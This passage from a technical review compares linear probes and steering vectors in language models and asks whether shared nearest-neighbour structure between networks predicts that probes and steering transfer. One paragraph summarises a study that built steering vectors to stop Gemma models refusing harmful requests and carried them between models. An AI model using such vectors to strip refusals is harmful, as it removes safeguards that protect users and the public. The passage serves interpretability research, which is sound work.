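Adding Δμ therefore raises the score of every probe that separates the classes perfectly, and a large enough multiple moves any negative example across the cut. But Δμ may itself be a poor probe. On the lifted rings, the estimated vector (0.3, 0.1, 0.3) has an AUC of about 0.55, although a perfect cut exists. The rings differ in height by 0.3, while the x and y coordinates vary by up to 4 within the outer ring, so a small error in the first two weights outweighs the contribution of the third, which separates the rings. The team would need about 5,600 inputs from each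 ring for a typical error to be small enough that the vector orders every pair correctly.

The remedy is to give less weight to directions in which the activations vary widely within each class. The within-class covariance matrix, Σ, records this variation. The Fisher discriminant, a standard method from statistics, uses it to adjust the difference of means:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Among all directions, this one gives the largest gap between the average scores of the two classes relative to the spread of scores within them.

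For example, suppose two classes form normally distributed clouds whose means differ by (2, 2). Each cloud has a standard deviation of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The AUC of a probe with weights w is then

AUC = Φ(w · Δμ / √(2 w · Σw))

The difference of means has an AUC of 0.75. The Fisher discriminant divides each coordinate of Δμ by the variance along that coordinate, which gives the direction (0.125, 2) and an AUC of 0.93.

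In this example, the difference of means is a better steering vector than the Fisher discriminant. Adding the difference, (2, 2), to the cloud without the concept places it exactly on top of the cloud with the concept. Moving the cloud the same distance along the discriminant leaves its centre 2.0 away from the centre of the cloud with the concept. The discriminant is a good probe because it mostly ignores the first axis, but the classes differ along that axis, so steering has to move the cloud along it too. On the rings, adding the difference of means does not move one class onto the other, because the two classes have different shapes.

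### From the best probe to the difference of means

Earlier studies had compared trained probes with the difference of means as steering directions. Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between the two:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, rescaled to length 1

Here I is the identity matrix, and the number λ controls how much the covariance matters. The direction depends heavily on Σ when λ is small and approaches Δμ as λ grows. Σ also has no inverse when there are fewer examples than coordinates, and adding λI fixes this. On the lifted rings, λ = 0.1 turns the noisy estimate (0.3, 0.1, 0.3) into weights of about (0.22, 0.07, 3), which order every pair correctly.

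The experiments covered Δμ itself and 13 values of λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per coordinate. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, each at a layer a little before the middle.

Sadeghi and Becker compared directions only at strengths that produced the same small side effect, measured as the shift in the model's predictions on neutral sentences. They measured the steering effect for truthfulness as the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one, and for sentiment as the change in the odds of a positive word over a negative one.

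Probing worked best near λ = τ, where the AUC on held-out texts was 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 at Δμ. Steering worked best much closer to Δμ, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. This held for both concepts in all three models, and in 59 of 60 combinations of concept, model and layer when the experiment covered ten layers per model.

It is less certain how much worse the probe's direction steers, because the probe and the steering used different texts in the main experiment. For example, the sentiment probe used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained the first 24 words and an unfinished sentence. A second experiment used matching texts.

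| Concept | Model | Best probe AUC | Steering effect at λ = τ, relative to Δμ | The same with matching texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

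The value of 1.30 arises mainly because Δμ became much weaker in Gemma when the instructions were removed from the prompt. A result for sentiment was equally fragile. An intermediate direction initially steered 27–56% more strongly than Δμ, but with matching texts this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. In all six cases, the best steering direction was still closer to Δμ than the best probe was.

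Most of the pattern follows if only the part of a push that points along Δμ changes behaviour. The steering effect is then proportional to the strength of the push times the cosine of its angle with Δμ. In these models, the directions at the probe end had cosines of only 0.25–0.46 with Δμ. For the same side effect, they could be pushed 1.3–1.5 times as hard as Δμ, which was not enough to make up for the low cosines. This rule predicted where the best steering directions lay in all six cases, although it underestimated the effects in Gemma.

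Gemma also has the clearest example of a vector that steers the model but works poorly as a probe. Its difference of means had an AUC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet adding it changed the model's answers about as much as in the other models. Most of the vector's length probably lies along directions in which activations vary widely but which have little to do with the concept, as with the noisy estimate on the rings.

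The same vector can also affect some inputs far more than others. In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards saying "I don't know" on factual questions. Abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma on questions the model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, but by only 5, 4 and 2 points on those it had answered wrongly but consistently.

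A probe can detect a failure that steering along fixed directions does not fix. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A linear probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering with fixed vectors on 1,273 questions, and none produced a meaningful improvement. Steering against refusals with the same code worked, so a software fault is unlikely to explain this.

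Liu argues that the direction for these errors overlaps too much with directions the model needs for the task. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions made almost no difference. But always guessing the more common type of error would have been 66.7% accurate, so the probe's signal was weak, and the result is less surprising than it would be for a probe with an AUC of 0.96.

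### Steering along a curve

Steering in a straight line can skip every input between the start and the end, as the arc shows. Suppose an activation moves in equal steps from one end of the data to the other. On the segment, it passes every intermediate input in turn. On the arc, the straight path runs along the base of the semicircle, where there is no data. The nearest input is the left end for the first half of the path and the right end for the second half. The activation therefore appears to jump from the coldest input to the hottest without passing through the comfortable ones, although the two networks have identical neighbour lists at every k.

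In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found jumps of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Days of the week and months formed loops, while letters and ages formed open curves. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities to show how its answers normally change from one value to the next.

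They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points in turn, taken from either the fitted curve or the straight line between the same two averages. Along the curve, probability shifted smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day. The table shows the average departure of the outputs from the curve of normal answers, and also the correlation between distances among activations and distances along the output curve.

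| Task | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight-line distance | Departure, steering along the curve | Departure, straight-line steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve reduced the departure by a factor of 2.8 on average. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow the normal sequence of answers. The paths they found bent in roughly the same way as the activation curve, and in all four tasks they followed it much more closely than the straight line did.

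A similar effect occurred in a small video model that predicts the movement of a car on a hill. Steering the model's representation of the car's position along a straight line produced frames with a blurred or ambiguous car, which then jumped to its destination. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill.

These results do not show that curved steering would be better for the concepts that safety teams usually steer. Both paths have the same end points, so the comparison is mostly about the values in between, which may not be meaningful for a yes-or-no concept. Wurgaft and colleagues also used tasks with single-token answers and a known order, which they used to fit the curves. They name refusal and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) as harder, untested cases.

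### Carrying steering vectors between language models

Several studies have used affine maps to transfer steering vectors between models, and most report at least partial success. Sadeghi and Becker compared steering vectors with probes most directly. They used the neutral-text maps described earlier to transfer both between every pair of their three models, and measured how much of the receiving model's own performance each kept.

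| Concept | Model pairs | Probe: share of above-chance AUC kept | Difference of means: share of steering effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 6 | 81–91% | 44–69% |
| Sentiment | 6 | 86–91% | 65–93% |
| No correct answer known | 6 | 89–96% | 30–79% |

The first two rows were the main test, and steering kept less than probing in 11 of their 12 cases. Before running the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to call a tool shared if it kept at least 80% and weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. By those rules, one case was shared for probing only, two were shared for both, and nine were inconclusive, so they describe the result as a tendency.

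That caution is justified because AUC has a ceiling of 1, and near it a probe can become noticeably worse while its AUC barely changes. On a scale without this ceiling, the carried probes kept 65–79% of the separation between the classes, and steering kept less than the probes did in 9 cases instead of 11. The cases also overlap because they all come from three models. The maps explained 13–47% of the variance for concept texts, compared with 48–70% for neutral texts, so part of the steering loss may come from the maps.

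Transferring a probe or steering vector to another model with the wrong formula can ruin it. Probes transferred into Gemma with the formula for steering vectors kept between −10% and 17% of the above-chance AUC, while those transferred with the correct formula kept 86–91%. Gemma's difference-of-means vector hardly steered the other two models when transferred with the formula for probes.

The angle between a carried vector and the receiving model's own vector was also a poor guide to how well the carried vector steered. For sentiment, the vectors carried into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own difference-of-means vector, yet they produced 72% and 70% of its effect.

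Within a single model family, steering vectors can transfer almost perfectly for one behaviour and fail for another. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) reports this for the Gemma 2 experiment mentioned earlier, which used the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. Vectors that set the reply language transferred almost fully for some languages and hardly at all for others, and more common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results overall.

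Chen and colleagues' maps also lose information in one direction. On the rings, going from A to B and back recovers every point exactly, but going from B to A and back replaces every height with the average. Similarly, mapping the smaller Gemma model's activations to the larger model's space and back raised the error in next-token prediction by less than 1%, while mapping the larger model's activations to the smaller space and back raised it by 13%. A steering vector that depends on information the smaller space lacks would be lost in that second round trip.

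Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, reached a more optimistic conclusion using the same two sizes of Gemma 2. They built difference-of-means vectors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and used an affine map to transfer them in both directions between the models. The transferred vectors had about the same effect as vectors built in the receiving model, although each measurement averaged only 15 responses. On multiple-choice tests of behaviour, the effects of the two kinds of vector were highly correlated for most tasks.

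Their formula applies the whole affine map to the steering vector, including the constant shift. This is questionable because the shift should cancel, as explained earlier. Leaving it in adds the same unrelated offset to every carried vector. On the rings, it could make a vector nonzero when it should be zero.

According to Bello and colleagues, however, a concurrent study by Oozeer and colleagues (2025) reported mixed or negative results for affine maps and mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder, which compresses its input and rebuilds an output from the compressed form. Oozeer and colleagues trained their map on the same data they used to derive the steering vectors. This avoids the problem that neutral text may rarely contain the concept, but a team that can run the labelled texts through the new model can also compute that model's difference of means directly.

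A nonlinear map does not turn a steering vector in one network into a single steering vector in another. In the lift from network A to network B, for example, adding (1, 0) to the inner point (1, 0) in A moves it to (2, 0) and raises its height in B by 0.3. Adding the same vector to (−1, 0) moves it to the centre and lowers its height in B by 0.1. A nonlinear map can therefore carry over steered activations one at a time, but each input may need a different steering vector in the second network.

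Of these studies, only *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* also compared local neighbourhoods. It examined the vectors that models store for individual tokens, rather than activations. It expressed each vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours and found similar weights in models from the same family. It then used a linear map, fitted to the output vectors of 100,000 tokens, to transfer steering vectors between models. These were vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal in Llama 3 models, and for toxicity in GPT-2 models. In most cases, the transferred vectors had effects similar to those of the target model's own vectors.

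The two families in the steering tests also had similar overall arrangements of tokens, so neighbour agreement may not explain why the transfer worked. The Gemma 2 models would have been a better test because their neighbour weights were similar but their tables of cosine similarities were only weakly correlated. The study did not include steering transfer between them.

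## Do trained networks differ in this way?

The arc and the lifted rings kept every input's ten nearest neighbours the same. Trained networks usually share far fewer. On a standard set of 1,024 image–caption pairs, for example, an image model and a language model shared only one or two of every ten neighbours. Studies of trained networks therefore show how overlap relates to successful transfer when overlap is low, but they give little direct evidence on whether a concept can stop being linearly decodable while overlap stays high.

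### The Platonic and Aristotelian hypotheses

Much of the current interest in shared neighbours comes from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow more capable, whether they learn from images or text. The main evidence was that more capable language models shared more neighbours with image models.

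Gröger and colleagues showed that a network's size alone can raise many similarity scores. CKA is especially affected. If two unrelated networks each have d independent coordinates of equal variance, their CKA on n inputs is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 coordinates, that is 0.8. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which reduces the inflation, but wider networks still tend to score higher. Neighbour overlap largely avoids this because its chance level, k/(n−1), does not depend on width.

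When researchers report the best score over all pairs of layers, greater depth inflates that score further because there are more pairs to choose from. Two 24-layer networks give 576 pairs, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304.

The proposed correction, calibration, compares a score with the scores that chance would produce. Researchers shuffle the inputs of one network, which pairs each activation with the activation for a random input, and recompute the score. After many shuffles, they find the threshold c that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For an original score s with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

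(s − c) / (1 − c)

or 0 if s is below c. If s is the best score over all pairs of layers, each shuffle must also yield a best score over all pairs of layers.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows each score's correlation with the language model's capability.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
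| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap (k = 10) | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Procrustes distance measures how far apart two point clouds remain after one is shifted, scaled and rotated or reflected to fit the other as closely as possible. Like CKA, it depends on the whole arrangement of points. Its link with capability weakened sharply, while the link between neighbour overlap and capability hardly changed.

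A version of CKA that gives weight only to close inputs, but still depends on how close they are, showed no agreement between networks on short distances after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods but not on shared distances. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours. If they are right, networks are converging on a kind of agreement that the segment and the arc already have in full, even though only the arc has a flat cut for "comfortable temperature".

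### Overlap in larger samples

Even the evidence from neighbours may be weaker than it looks. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that in a set of 1,024 inputs, two networks may share a neighbour only because the set contains nothing closer. In a set of millions, an image model might place a car photo nearest to a photo of another car in the same pose, while a language model might place the photo's caption nearest to a caption that names the same make. Both neighbours are reasonable, but the two networks would not share them.

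Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 original inputs and looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. At k = 10, the overlap between the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 among 1,024 inputs to 0.008 among 15 million, and at k = 1 it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The overlap stayed stable when k was always 1% of the collection. Pairs of models that handle the same kind of data still had overlaps of 0.35–0.62 in the larger collections, so collection size alone does not explain the drop.

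With a million inputs and k = 10, more capable language models no longer clearly shared more neighbours with DINOv2, but the trend returned when k was 1% of the inputs. On the original 1,024 inputs, overlap levelled off in recent language models when Koepke and colleagues measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, but partly continued to rise when they used two older measures of language ability.

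In a further experiment, Koepke and colleagues found that image and language models agree most in their strongest directions of variation. Using ImageNet photographs and detailed captions of them, they ranked all the distances between inputs in each network and correlated the two rankings. The correlation between an image model and a language model was 0.75 with only the three strongest directions and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Between two models of the same kind, the correlation did not fall in this way, so the weaker directions are not just noise.

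This pattern could matter for probes because a probe for a broad category such as "animal" may depend on strong directions that both networks share, while a probe for a finer concept may depend on weaker directions that are arranged differently in each. The probe for "outer ring" depended on a weak direction of this kind.

Shi and colleagues agree that overlap falls at a fixed k, but attribute at least part of the fall to scale, because an input's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger sample. In their tests with sentence encoders, overlap stayed nearly stable when k was a fixed share of the inputs, much as Koepke and colleagues had found. The two groups disagree mainly about interpretation. Koepke and colleagues hold that convergence on a single representation would also require agreement on fine differences, and that this agreement disappears.

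The collapse would also fit the earlier conjecture that overlap vanishes if one network separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together. For example, two nearly identical captions can belong to very different photographs.

Shi and colleagues also question whether the trend in CKA really disappears after calibration. The best true score and the best shuffled score can come from different layers, so calibration may correct for a chance level that has little to do with the layers that match. For example, if the best CKA rises from 0.50 for a small model to 0.55 for a large one, while the threshold from shuffling rises from 0.30 to 0.42, the calibrated score falls from 0.29 to 0.22.

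Similarly, calibration changed the trend for the first generation of LLaMA models from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end of the network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They conclude that whether models converge on the same overall arrangement remains an open question.

### Overlap before and after a linear map

How similar two representations look can depend on which maps between them researchers allow. Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, using images of the same 16,384 astronomical objects from two telescope surveys that differ in depth, resolution and colour filters. For each of 16 models from five families, they compared the activations for one survey's images with those for the other's.

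On 3,277 held-out objects, the average overlap at k = 10 was 0.022, about seven times the chance level of 0.003. Hoy and colleagues used the remaining objects to fit an affine map from the first survey's activations to the second's. On the held-out objects, this map raised the average overlap to 0.042.

Rotation and uniform scaling leave every cosine similarity unchanged, so they cannot explain the increase. The fitted maps stretched some directions far more than others. Depending on the model, a typical direction's stretch differed from the average by a factor of roughly 6 to 23. But most of this uneven stretching had little effect on neighbours. In the median model, about 5% of the directions were enough to produce 90% of the gain in overlap.

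This is like the stretched rectangle, but with real activations. If the affine map is reversible, it does not change which concepts are linearly separable in the first survey's activations. Yet after mapping, those activations share nearly twice as many neighbours with the second survey's. The low initial score is therefore weak evidence that the two sets of activations need different kinds of classifier, and the higher score is not evidence that every probe on one set has a counterpart on the other.

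The gain from the map grew with model size in all five families, while neighbour overlap without a map rose only weakly. Larger models were thus easier to translate linearly. The effect was weaker and less consistent in the opposite direction, from the second survey to the first.

### Overlap and transfer in one experiment

In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured overlap and transfer on the same language models. They wanted a detector that could find hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers, in models it had not been trained on. They trained a small nonlinear detector on one model's activations and applied it unchanged to another's, for five pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families.

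With raw activations, overlap was 0.03–0.11 and the AUC after transfer was 0.47–0.52, which is no better than guessing. That overlap is low but typical of comparisons between different models or different kinds of data.

| Comparison at k = 10 | Inputs searched | Overlap | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model and language model (Koepke and colleagues) | 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.010 |
| The same models | 15 million | 0.008 | below 0.000001 |
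| One model, two telescope surveys (Hoy and colleagues) | 3,277 | 0.022 | 0.003 |
| The same, after an affine map | 3,277 | 0.042 | 0.003 |
| Two language models (Deng and colleagues) | 5,000 | 0.03–0.11 | 0.002 |

The test on raw activations used no fitted map between models, so the failed transfer need not be due to the low overlap. Deng and colleagues gave all activations a common length of 8,192 by spreading each model's coordinates over fixed positions and filling the gaps with zeros. The zeros leave every distance unchanged, so they do not affect overlap, but they also do not match one model's coordinates with another's.

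A probe copied from one network to another without a map between their coordinates can do no better than chance, even if the two networks have identical geometry. Suppose a concept is present at (1, 1) and (1, −1) in network A and absent at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A probe with weights (1, 0) has an AUC of 1. Network B has the same four points with the two coordinates swapped. The distances between points are the same, and a new probe with weights (0, 1) also has an AUC of 1. But the old probe has an AUC of 0.5 in B, because it uses a coordinate that is unrelated to the concept.

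A pilot test by Deng and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained three kinds of hallucination detector, including a difference-of-means probe, on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B. All three kinds worked well on the model they were trained on, so each model's activations held enough information to detect hallucinations. But when copied to the other two models, the detectors fell close to chance. By contrast, Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes between models using fitted affine maps, and those probes kept most of their above-chance AUC.

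The two results are not directly comparable, because Deng and colleagues used each model's own answers, so the texts and labels also differed between models. But together they suggest that two networks can look far less compatible than they are when compared without a map between their representations.

Deng and colleagues then tested relational features, which summarise how the parts of a model's activations relate to one another. For the token-level feature, they measured the distances between several tokens' activations and used these distances as weights in an average. Other features used relations between layers or between blocks of coordinates, and one combined all three kinds of relation.

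| Feature | Overlap | AUC after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.03–0.11 | 0.47–0.52 |
| Relations between layers | 0.10–0.24 | 0.56–0.60 |
| Relations between tokens | 0.17–0.30 | 0.62–0.67 |
| Relations between blocks of coordinates | 0.07–0.21 | 0.64–0.67 |
| All three combined | 0.15–0.30 | 0.69–0.73 |

All the relational features had higher overlap than raw activations and transferred better. However, relations between layers transferred clearly worse than relations between blocks, despite having slightly higher overlap. Deng and colleagues conclude that overlap and transfer are related but not equivalent.

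It is also unclear whether shared neighbourhoods caused the improvement. The token-level feature is a weighted average of the padded activations, so its coordinates are no better matched than before. Mismatched coordinates therefore cannot explain the whole difference between raw and relational features. The detector may have relied on a property that does not depend on the coordinates, such as the overall size of the activations.

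The gain from these simple features was modest. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a model's answer is under that same model, had an AUC of about 0.63 without a trained detector. The full CHORD system learns which relations to use and trains on several models at once. It had an average AUC of 0.79–0.83 when tested on Llama or Qwen models with that whole family left out of training.

### Choosing pairs of models

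Neighbour overlap has been more successful at predicting which models work well together. Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, tested it on 72 pairs of image and text models. For each pair, they used captioned images to fit two linear maps into a shared 512-dimensional space. They then measured how often the caption nearest to an image was correct.

Overlap before fitting correlated with this accuracy at 0.84 on one dataset and 0.83 on another, compared with 0.63 and 0.68 for CKA. The correlation also held within each of the six families of image models, so it does not only reflect large differences between families.

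Their full score, COMPASS, multiplies a pair's overlap by the image model's average overlap with a range of text models. This raised the correlations to 0.90 and 0.91. In a second test, they fine-tuned copies of an image model on different tasks, averaged the weights of two copies, and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. Across 392 merges, the correlation with retained accuracy was 0.67 for overlap, 0.70 for COMPASS and 0.25 for CKA.

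For matching images with captions, COMPASS gives an image model a higher score if it shares many neighbours with text models in general, but for merging it gives a higher score to a model that shares few neighbours with other image models. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that defining this part of the score requires knowledge of the application and that there is no universal formula for it.

In an earlier comparison, *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on the activations of 19 vision models. They checked whether classifiers trained on similar activations made similar predictions, including which classes they confused and which images they got wrong. Procrustes distance and CKA, which use the whole arrangement of activations, matched the similarity in predictions better than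 the other measures tested, including neighbour overlap.

The two studies are compatible because the COMPASS experiments measure whether two models can be combined, while Bo and colleagues measure whether linear classifiers on two models behave alike. Bo and colleagues also compared trained networks with untrained ones, and the two groups differ greatly in both geometry and behaviour. A score that separates these groups well will tend to match behaviour better, even if it is less sensitive to differences between trained networks.

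Bo and colleagues also found that linear predictivity, which measures how well a regression predicts one model's activations from another's, was only moderately related to behaviour. The map from the flat rings to the lifted ones showed how a nearly perfect fit can still fail to preserve a linear probe.

### Averages over pairs and single concepts

Even a perfect correlation between overlap and average probe performance across pairs of models does not guarantee that any particular concept transfers. Suppose a study transfers probes for 20 concepts between many pairs of models and reports the average above-chance AUC for each pair. For 19 concepts, this AUC rises with overlap, but the probe for the remaining concept always falls to chance. The average over all 20 is then 0.95 times the average over the 19, so its correlation with overlap is the same as it would be without the failed concept.

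Such failures can also go unnoticed in measures of overall performance. If a concept affects only 1% of the captions in a retrieval test, losing it can lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. But a safety team may care about one rare concept, such as deception.

A correlation of 0.84 also allows exceptions among pairs, since a straight-line prediction from overlap explains about 71% of the variance in accuracy. A team can use overlap to decide which pairs to try first, but it still needs to test the pair it chooses.

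### Different activations, similar outputs

A network's internal arrangement can also change greatly while its outputs stay nearly the same. *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding such changes. Starting from a trained network, the method identifies directions in which small changes to the weights barely affect the outputs. It moves the weights in one of these directions, restores the outputs with a few steps of ordinary training, and repeats. The search can also have a goal, such as minimizing CKA with the original network.

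Huang and colleagues first tested small recurrent networks, which process inputs one step at a time, on a task of remembering three yes-or-no values. The original networks stored the eight possible combinations as fixed points at the corners of a cube. After an undirected search, the fixed points had merged into a continuous surface with eight distinct regions. Searches that aimed for a low CKA moved the activations much further from the original than separately trained networks were from one another. All the networks still solved the task with over 99.9% accuracy.

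In image models trained on ImageNet, the search found activations that differed more from the original activations than those of any independently trained model in the comparison, and more than those of untrained models.

In the recurrent network from the undirected search, the activations kept drifting while the memory stayed the same. Most of the drift was in directions that the output layer ignores. If the output layer computes w · h and a change u satisfies w · u = 0, then

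w · (h + u) = w · h

so the output stays the same however large u is. If u is large and differs between inputs, it can replace most of their nearest neighbours without affecting the concept that w detects.

Huang and colleagues used CKA and a comparison of dynamics to measure the change in their recurrent networks, so the share of neighbours that changed is unknown. The experiment still suggests that similar outputs do not reliably indicate similar activations. Keeping the outputs fixed preserves only the information that the output layer uses, so a probe for any other property could improve or fail as the activations change.

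### Measuring decodability concept by concept

None of these studies compares the linear decodability of individual concepts between networks with high overlap. Such an experiment would need pairs of networks with a wide range of overlaps, including some close to 1. Koepke and colleagues' pairs of similar models, with overlaps of 0.35–0.62, would be a starting point, and copies of one model with different amounts of fine-tuning could supply higher values. Researchers would need to measure overlap at several values of k, on texts that contain the concepts they plan to test.

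Researchers would then choose perhaps 100 concepts before looking at either network. The list should include compound concepts, such as the XOR of two simpler ones, because researchers usually probe concepts for which linear probes tend to work. For each concept, they would train a new linear probe in each network on the same inputs and compare the AUCs on held-out inputs. Training new probes avoids the problem of mismatched coordinates, since no probe trained on one network is applied to the other.

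A nonlinear probe would help explain any gap. If the linear probe fails in network B but the nonlinear one works, B probably holds the information in a curved arrangement. If both fail, B may not hold the information, and bending alone cannot be the cause.

The test sets would have to be large. With 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples, a useless probe's AUC has a standard deviation of 0.013, according to the formula Hai and Li used. If errors in the two networks were independent, the AUCs of two useless probes would differ by more than 0.036 about 5% of the time. Among 100 concepts, about five such gaps could arise by chance, so any large gap would need a second test on new inputs.

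Researchers could check the method by adding an artificial coordinate to one network's activations, as the lift does on the rings. A small coordinate that depends on the squared distance from the average activation should hardly affect overlap, but it should make "far from the average" much easier for a linear probe to detect. If the experiment did not detect this change, it would probably miss natural warps of the same size.

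A more demanding test could adapt Huang and colleagues' search to make one concept undetectable by linear probes, rather than to minimise CKA, while keeping the outputs and a smooth approximation of neighbour overlap nearly constant. Success would show that a concept can stop being linearly decodable in a working network without the network losing its nearest-neighbour structure. Only the survey of ordinary networks could show how often normal training has this effect.

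## What kind of agreement would be enough?

If a reversible affine map relates two networks' activations, every linear probe on one network has a counterpart on the other. High neighbour overlap does not guarantee this. Separately trained networks never match exactly, so it also matters how large the error in the map can be before probes stop transferring, and whether there is any reason to expect errors that small in real networks.

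### An exact affine match

Suppose that network B's activation for every input is

h_B = M h_A + s

where the matrix M has an inverse and s is a fixed shift. The earlier formula for carrying a probe from network A to network B is then exact:

w · h_A + b = (M⁻ᵀw) · h_B + (b − w · M⁻¹s)

where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of M. The new probe gives every input exactly the same score as before, so its AUC and its errors are also the same.

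The four activations from the first example show this. The concept was present at (3, 1) and (5, 3) and absent at (0, 2) and (2, 0), and the probe with w = (1, 1) and b = −3 gave scores of 1, 5, −1 and −1. Suppose network B doubles the first coordinate and adds 1, and halves the second. The activations become (7, 0.5), (11, 1.5), (1, 1) and (5, 0). A probe with w = (0.5, 2) and b = −3.5 gives them the same scores as before.

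A steering vector v becomes Mv. Since (M⁻ᵀw) · (Mv) = w · v, adding the steering vector raises the probe's score by the same amount in both networks.

This works because any affine change of coordinates turns a weighted sum plus a constant into another weighted sum plus a constant. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) ask which other types of probe have this property. They consider families of continuous scores that have finitely many adjustable weights and allow any weighted combination of their members. The only such families that stay the same under every reversible affine map are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1. Degree 2 adds squares and products of coordinates, which is enough to compute x² + y² and separate the flat rings.

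Restrictions on a probe can break the property. Lee and Kondor fitted a quadratic probe that could use only 50 chosen products of coordinates, and it failed completely after a change of coordinates, while an unrestricted quadratic probe had the same scores to within rounding error. A penalty on large weights has a milder effect. If network B shrinks the relevant direction a hundredfold, the matching probe needs a weight a hundred times as large, and training with a penalty may not find it.

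### How much error the margin allows

An approximate match is enough if the mismatch at every point is smaller than the margin. Suppose a flat cut separates the classes in one network with margin m, meaning that every point is at least m from the cut. We rotate and shift that network's cloud, together with the cut, to fit the other network's cloud as closely as possible. This changes no distances, so every point is still at least m from the cut. If every point is now less than m from its partner, moving it to its partner's position cannot take it across the cut, so the moved cut separates the classes in the second network too.

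The lifted rings show that this condition cannot be any looser. At c = 0.1, the inner ring is at height 0.1 and the outer ring at 0.4, so the cut halfway between them has a margin of 0.15. The best fit places the flat rings at height 0.25, which puts every point 0.15 from its partner. The displacement equals the margin, so the guarantee just fails, as it must, because no cut separates the flat rings. The displacement and margin are also equal for every other lift, at 1.5c.

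Two lifted networks can easily meet the condition. If one has c = 1 and the other c = 0.8, the best shift leaves every point 0.3 from its partner, well below the first network's margin of 1.5.

The guarantee depends on the largest displacement, but most scores are based on an average, which gives a weaker result. Only points that move by at least the margin m can cross the cut. If the root-mean-square displacement is δ, at most a fraction δ²/m² of inputs move that far. When δ is a tenth of m, at most 1% of inputs can cross, but these could include every input with the concept if it is present in only 1% of inputs.

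Concepts in trained networks also rarely have a clean margin. A probe with an AUC of 0.96 ranks 4% of positive–negative pairs in the wrong order, so any cut misclassifies some inputs. The guarantee then covers only the inputs that are farther from the cut than their displacement.

### What CKA averages over

Harvey and colleagues show that the linear version of CKA, the score introduced earlier for comparing distances up to a common scale, can also be interpreted in terms of probes. They assign each input a target value, such as +1 if a concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and fit a readout in each network with a penalty on the size of its weights. They then multiply the two readouts' scores for each input and add up the products to get the networks' agreement on that set of targets. Linear CKA is the average agreement over random sets of targets, divided by a factor that makes two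 identical clouds score 1.

If the activations are centred and the penalty is the one that corresponds to CKA, the readout for a yes-or-no target points exactly along the difference between the two class means. CKA therefore averages the agreement between difference-of-means probes over all possible labellings, almost none of which correspond to a meaningful concept.

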